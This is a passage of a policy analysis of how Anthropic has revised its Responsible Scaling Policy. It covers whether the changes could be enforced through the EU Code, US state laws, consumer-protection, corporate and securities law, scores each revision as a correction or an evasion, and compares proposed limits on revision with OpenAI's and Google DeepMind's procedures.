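These rules did not limit the revisions of 2025, because the European Commission published the final Code after both had taken effect. The February 2026 rewrite came after the Code, but the Commission could not yet enforce the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission's powers to request information, examine models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. It also says companies can show that they comply with the Act without following the Code, and the Commission says that following the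 Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

The Code applies to the framework that a company uses to comply with it. If Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework rather than the RSP, it can loosen the RSP without changing anything the AI Office reviews. Enforcement will also depend on the AI Office's staff. The experts who led the Code's drafting recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people and thought it needed many more specialists.

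The table compares the rules for changing each kind of document.

| | RSP, version 3.4 | California | New York, from 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of a change, and when | The public, by the effective date | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days |
| Must the company give reasons? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the new text must contain | No minimum | Ten topics | Ten topics, in detail | Acceptable-risk criteria and state-of-the-art practices |
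| Who can enforce it from outside | Nobody | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

### Contracts and broken promises

Someone who wanted to hold Anthropic to an old version of the RSP might sue under more general laws. A contract claim would usually fail because Anthropic published the policy to the world and did not exchange it for anything. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if the promise was clear and someone lost something by reasonably relying on it. Even an employee who turned down another job because of the duty to pause would struggle to show that it was reasonable to rely on the duty lasting, because the same policy explained how Anthropic could change it. If a claim did succeed, the court would be more likely to award compensation than to order a pause.

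If a signed contract with a customer or business partner required Anthropic to follow a particular version of the RSP, revising the policy would not remove that obligation. No such clause is public. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

Consumer-protection law is more promising because a state can use it without showing that anyone had a contract. For example, PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued in June under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also alleged fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages and a court order. A state can evidently try to use a company's public statements about safety against it, since the first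 numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) consists of the words "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls.

A similar case against Anthropic would have to distinguish a false statement from a broken promise. If Anthropic had said that its security met a standard when it didn't, the statement would have been false when it was made. Its promise to pause concerned the future, so a state would generally have to show that Anthropic never meant to keep it or misled people about how firm it was. Staff were already discussing replacing the policy when Anthropic repeated the promise in version 2.2. A state could cite that as evidence, but a company can sincerely follow a policy while debating whether to replace it.

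A state would have a better argument that Anthropic overstated how firm its commitments were. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his personal account of the rewrite, Karnofsky acknowledged that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself. Anthropic would respond with his other point, that it had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. Consumer law generally looks at the overall impression a statement creates, so a warning in a footnote might not be enough. However, the state would also have to show that the impression mattered to customers, and probably few of them chose Claude because Anthropic might one day stop training a later model.

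### Directors and investors

Anthropic's directors could breach their duty to balance profit against the public interest if they approved a revision without considering its effect on safety. But Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where courts normally uphold such a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. A revision based on Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would make the world less safe would probably pass that test, even if the argument were wrong.

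How carefully the board decides could matter more than the contents of the revision. A board would be well protected if it had studied a change for months, but it would have more trouble showing that it was informed if it had approved the change in an afternoon, just before a model reached a threshold.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce Delaware's balancing duty, so the people most exposed to a catastrophe cannot bring this kind of case. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring when it listed its shares in November 2026. A moderately wealthy shareholder who believed that a revision betrayed the company's purpose could now sue, although winning would still be difficult.

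Under US securities law, the share offering also made Anthropic liable to investors for material false statements and misleading omissions in its registration statement, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. The legal protection that listed companies have for many of their forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore had good reason to correct its statements about the AI research threshold before its shares began trading.

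A later revision would not by itself make the prospectus false, because courts judge a registration statement as of the date it took effect. Investors would have a stronger case if Anthropic had already decided by then to loosen the RSP but presented the existing policy as a safeguard without disclosing that decision. For statements made after the offering, investors would generally have to prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

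Investors would also need to have lost money because of the deception, and their interests may differ from the public's. Loosening a safety rule can raise a company's expected profits, at least until something goes wrong. A shareholder who profits from a weaker policy has no loss to recover, even if the revision endangers other people.

The policy's wording also affects this risk. In 2017, a federal appeals court in California ruled that investors could not sue Hewlett-Packard over its chief executive's breach of the company's ethics code, because the code set out aspirations and did not promise that everyone would follow it. The early versions of the RSP, with their "binding constraints" and specific consequences, would have been harder to describe as aspirations. The non-binding goals that Anthropic has set since February 2026 give investors less to sue over if the company misses them.

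## Telling a correction from an evasion, and rules that would limit revision

Anthropic wrote the first RSP before it had built a model that needed ASL-3 protections, so some of the requirements were likely to be wrong and had to be open to correction. But Anthropic also has to follow the requirements it revises, so it could use a revision to avoid one it finds burdensome. Outsiders would have trouble telling the difference, because in both cases they see a new version number and a few lines in a changelog.

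### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and he orders the men to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made this the standard example of precommitment, in which a person who expects to judge badly later removes some of his own options now. Anthropic's staff used the image to reassure people about the old policy. In 2026, Holden Karnofsky used it to describe the reading of the policy that he wanted people to give up.

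A company can bind itself with a policy only if the people enforcing it refuse later requests to loosen it. At Anthropic, the board comes closest to filling that role, but it acts on proposals from the chief executive, who is one of the people the policy is meant to bind. Directors are also under some of the same pressures, since they too have to think about revenue and competitors.

Elster's Ulysses binds himself for his own sake, but the economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in people who bind themselves to influence others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he pointed out that a company benefits from the right to be sued, because otherwise nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it. A promise changes what other people do only if they expect the promiser to keep it once doing so has become a burden. Anthropic wanted its duty to pause to influence rivals and governments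 as well as its own staff, but it gave nobody outside the company a way to enforce that duty.

Karnofsky also stressed that a firm commitment, which can keep a company from doing the wrong thing later, makes it harder to do the right thing if the company predicted the future badly. Ulysses knew where the Sirens were and when his ship would be past them, but Anthropic had no comparable knowledge of the risks ahead in 2023. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can yet write down reliable conditions for a pause, though he has a private document on the circumstances he thinks would justify one.

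His argument is strong against detailed promises about future safeguards but weaker against rules about how a promise may change, because a company can promise a month's notice before it loosens a requirement without predicting how AI will develop.

### Six tests for a revision

The easiest thing to check is whether a revision tightens or loosens the policy, and one that tightens it rarely needs a defence. If it loosens a rule, the next thing to check is how soon the rule could have applied. A company gains little immediately from loosening a rule years before it could apply, but a great deal from doing so a week before. Karnofsky accepted a version of this point when he argued that a change at the last possible moment would send other developers a worse signal than a principled revision made earlier.

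A change is also more likely to be a correction if the company stated its reason publicly before needing it, since a reason that first appears alongside the change may have been chosen to justify it. If Karnofsky published his private document, outsiders could later compare it with what Anthropic did. New evidence and a new obligation that replaces some of the lost protection both count in the company's favour.

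The last test, whether the company could have met the old requirement, is the hardest to interpret. If it could have, it had less to avoid by revising the policy. If it couldn't, the requirement may have been unreasonable, but the duty to pause existed for cases in which safeguards weren't ready.

The table applies these tests to all eight revisions up to version 3.4.

| Version | Direction | Nearness of a requirement | Reason public earlier? | New evidence cited? | Added in exchange | Could Anthropic have met the old text? |
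|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Mixed | None known to be near, but Anthropic had just missed some testing rules | Partly | A year's experience, no test results | AI research threshold; burden of proof on Anthropic | The deadline, yes; the 6x buffer, no |
| 2.1 | Mixed | 52 days before the first ASL-3 release | Not known | No | Second weapons threshold; stronger security for AI R&D-5 | Probably |
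| 2.2 | Loosening | 8 days before that release | Not known | No | Nothing | Doubtful |
| 3.0 | Mixed, mainly loosening | Perhaps within two years | Partly | Yes, mainly about cost and measurement | Risk Reports; Roadmap; some extra approvals | Only with a long pause, in Karnofsky's view |
| 3.1 | Mixed | 7 months before Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met | Readers had raised it | No | Nothing binding | Probably |
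| 3.2 | Tightening | None known to be near | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 3.3 | Mixed | None known to be near | Not known | No | Lower bar for harm; comparison fixed at 2023 | Yes |
| 3.4 | Mixed, mainly loosening | 4 months before Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met | Not known | No, a hypothetical case | Duty to disclose redactions | Probably |

That makes one tightening revision, one loosening revision and six mixed ones. The count makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because one small addition is enough to turn a loosening revision into a mixed one. Version 3.4, for example, added a requirement that Anthropic disclose when it has made redactions, but Anthropic noted in the changelog that its previous report already did so. The same version narrowed the group of employees entitled to a fully unredacted Risk Report from all regular-clearance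 staff to at least 200 people.

Version 3.1 is hard to classify for a different reason. Anthropic explained on its website that readers could have taken the threshold in version 3.0 to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier than doubling the pace of progress. Version 3.1 ruled out that interpretation, which loosened the policy for anyone who had held it. But Anthropic also stopped measuring against the progress of 2018 to 2024, which may have made the threshold easier to reach and the policy stricter.

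Versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4 mainly loosened the policy, version 3.2 mainly tightened it, and the other four could be classed either way. This split is weak evidence of evasion, because if honest corrections were equally likely to go in either direction, at least three of four would loosen the policy about 31% of the time (5 in 16). The direction of the revisions is informative only when combined with their timing and the reasons for them.

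Version 2.2 does worst on these tests. Its best defence is that Anthropic published an argument for the change. An argument that needs no new evidence can still be right, but Anthropic could have made this one in October 2024, when it first set out which attackers the standard covered.

Version 3.4 follows a similar pattern, but the stakes were lower because reaching the threshold no longer created a general duty to stop. Anthropic gave much better evidence for version 3.0 and offered much more in exchange, although that version removed far more from the policy. But neither that evidence nor the changelog for any version includes a measurement showing that a danger was smaller than Anthropic had thought.

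In Version 3.0, Anthropic openly decided that a promise was too burdensome to keep. This was more honest than an evasion but went further than a correction, so neither label fits well.

Karnofsky would object to weighing direction and timing at all. He wants people to judge a change on its merits, without a presumption against loosening the policy. That would be reasonable if outsiders had the facts and the time to do that before a change took effect. Under the present procedure they may have neither, so they have to rely on signs such as timing.

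He also rejected the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, because version 3.0 took him about a year of effort. But version 2.2 took effect 44 days after version 2.1. Version 3.0 took so long because the rewrite was large and many people had to agree to it. Nothing in the procedure slows down a small but important change.

### Rules that would limit revision

Five kinds of rule could make it harder for Anthropic to loosen the policy while still letting it tighten the policy immediately. The table gives estimates of what each would have changed, assuming a 30-day notice period.

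| Rule | May 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Old footnote applies when Claude Opus 4 is due for release; at most 22 days' delay | Rewrite takes effect on 26 March | Old threshold still applies on 15 July, the date the Risk Report covers |
| Freeze near a threshold | Blocks the change | Blocks changes for entry-level AI research; arguable for the rest | Blocks the new definition |
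| Consent of the trustees or an outsider | Someone outside management can refuse | Same, for a much larger change | Same, but with less reason to refuse |
| Old terms for models already in training | Claude Opus 4 stays under the old footnote | Duty to pause survives for existing models, then fades | Little effect |
| Legal minimum | Depends on whether the law covers insiders | Duty to stop survives if the law contains one | Company cannot move a threshold that the law defines |

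A **notice period** offers the most protection for the burden it imposes. Greenblatt argued in 2025 that outsiders need time to comment on a policy before it applies. Mowshowitz wrote on his blog thezvi in April 2026 that he would take Anthropic's use of the word "commitment" seriously if the company made clear that it could not change a commitment without a "slower and clear procedure".

In May 2025, a rule requiring a month's notice would have meant that Anthropic had to show that it met the old standard, find interim measures, or release Claude Opus 4 up to 22 days late. Twenty-two days is about half the delay that Anthropic chose for its next model in November 2026, when, as Nolan reported, its shares rose. The rule would have had little effect in February 2026, because no model was about to trigger a long pause within the month. But critics would have had a month to comment on the text,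 and the board could still have changed its mind.

The US Constitution contains a stricter rule of this type. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change to the pay of members of Congress cannot take effect until after the next House election, so members who vote for a raise have to face the voters before they can collect it.

A company could get around a notice period by publishing looser drafts of its policy long before it needed them, so that the month had already passed when a model approached a threshold. That would at least show its intentions early. It could also repeal the notice rule and loosen the policy the next day, so the rule would have to apply to its own repeal. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies in which following the old text was dangerous, and the company would be tempted to stretch that exception.

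A **freeze** is stricter. Once a company could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold, a freeze would bar it from loosening the threshold or the required safeguards until it had dealt with that model. Greenblatt came close to proposing this when he said a company should not normally weaken a policy substantially just as it takes effect, but he was describing good conduct and did not draft a rule.

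A freeze would probably have blocked the footnote change of May 2025, because Anthropic had already decided to protect its next model at ASL-3. It would also have blocked the new AI research threshold in July 2026, when neither Anthropic nor METR could rule out that the company had already crossed the threshold.

A company learns most about a danger when its models get close to it, and a freeze would stop the company from using that knowledge to relax a mistaken rule. An exception for changes that an independent reviewer confirmed as safe would reduce this problem. A freeze would also worsen the pressure on risk assessment that Karnofsky described, because a company could keep the option of changing its rules by finding that a model was below a threshold.

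A freeze on revisions would also give a company a reason to loosen its policy before the freeze began. Karnofsky considered the February rewrite urgent partly because he thought it might soon be too late to make it. He would have had another reason to hurry if he had expected a freeze.

Anthropic could require **consent from people outside management** by replacing "in consultation with the LTBT" with "with the approval of the LTBT" in the clause on policy changes. The published proposals are more about approving models than approving changes to the policy. GovAI suggested requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain level of capability. Mowshowitz wanted the board, the trustees, the chief executive and the RSO all to approve any substantial increase in capabilities, and would also have liked some of the technical staff to hold a veto.

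Nobody can say whether the trustees would have refused any of the three revisions. A veto would matter most for a change like the one in February 2026, where the issue was easy to understand though the consequences were hard to predict. The July revision concerned how to measure the pace of research, which an outside evaluator such as METR would have been better able to judge than the trustees.

Giving an outsider a veto has drawbacks. Karnofsky was wary of even letting outsiders review Risk Reports, because a reviewer who has seen secret information can criticise the company unfairly, and the company cannot fully answer in public. He also worried about finding reviewers without conflicts of interest. Many Anthropic employees share social circles with people in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to review the reports. A veto would make both problems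 more serious. The company could also avoid the veto by calling a change an interpretation, which the RSO can make alone.

**Keeping the old terms for models already in training** would prevent a company from changing a model's rules partway through its training. No prominent critic of the RSP seems to have proposed this, though pension rules and building codes are often changed this way. It would have worked well in May 2025. Anthropic would have had to protect the weights of Claude Opus 4 under the old footnote for as long as it kept them, and because its models share staff and computing systems, it would probably have applied the stricter standard to all of them.

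This rule protects less the more often a company releases models, and its protection would not have lasted long after the February 2026 revision. In April, Mowshowitz put the interval between model releases at about two months, so within a year most of Anthropic's work would have involved models started under the new policy. The rule would barely have affected the July revision, because the pace of AI research is a property of the whole company, not of a single model. A company could also escape the rule by restarting a training run or renaming a heavily modified model.

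A **legal minimum** is the only one of these rules that Anthropic could not repeal, and it has the most prominent supporter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency rules and similar measures were not enough. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei's November essay called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improved to match. He also wanted government agencies or licensed organisations to run mandatory tests.

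This is close to the duty that Anthropic deleted nine months earlier. The two positions are consistent, because Anthropic mainly objected to stopping alone, and a law would stop its American competitors too. Amodei described the company's recent voluntary steps as ones "which we hope to formalize over time", but stating that hope doesn't restrict how Anthropic next revises its policy.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield a company from liability for harm. Under such a law, a company that loosened its own policy to the legal minimum could still face claims that it had failed to take reasonable care.

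Laws are slow to correct, which is the strongest reason to keep some requirements voluntary. If Anthropic guessed wrong about autonomous replication, the mistake lasted thirteen months. A legislature might have left it in place for years. Mowshowitz also acknowledged the danger of giving a government an arbitrary veto over models, which it could use to pressure a company for unrelated reasons. Companies would try to avoid the law by lobbying over definitions. If parts of the law covered only commercial models, as Amodei's proposed risk assessments do, companies could avoid those parts by keeping their most capable systems for internal use.

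Revisions to a voluntary policy also affect what legal minimum is politically possible. Karnofsky observed that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do than what none of them does. Anthropic therefore made its stricter safeguards harder to require by law when it turned them into recommendations, even as its chief executive asked for a law with a similar effect.

### Vague rules need no revision

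Every limit except a legal minimum has the weakness that it applies only to changes in the text. A company that finds its text hard to change has a reason to write less into it. Version 3.4 already calls for a "strong argument" in many places where earlier versions listed or promised specific safeguards, and Anthropic can accept a weaker argument next year without changing the text. It can also change the goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap without revising the RSP, because they are in a separate document.

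Mowshowitz concluded that the company making an argument would presumably also decide whether it is strong enough. He also noted that version 3.0 had dropped the arrangements meant to keep Anthropic able to pause. A company that has not planned its finances and customer contracts around a possible pause may be unable to afford one, even if its policy requires it.

Limits on revision would therefore work best on short, specific requirements that Anthropic knows how to meet, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections in place. A long notice period before changing those requirements would be a small burden, because the company already intends to keep them. For safeguards that nobody has designed yet, the same limits would mostly encourage Anthropic to write vague requirements.

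Anthropic could also make a notice period more credible by writing it into its Frontier Compliance Framework. California's Attorney General could then probably sue if Anthropic loosened the RSP without giving that notice. This would give the company something like Schelling's right to be sued, but only for one narrow promise.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind can change their rules

Anthropic's procedure is stricter on paper than those its main rivals published in 2025. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal safety advisory group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides. The board can overrule a decision but does not have to approve it first. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it attached more conditions than Anthropic did in its footnote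 about competitors. OpenAI would have to publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promised to review the framework and its own adherence to it at least once a year, but it named no board or outside body that had to approve changes. Neither company promised advance notice, so a 30-day notice rule at Anthropic would have gone further than both.
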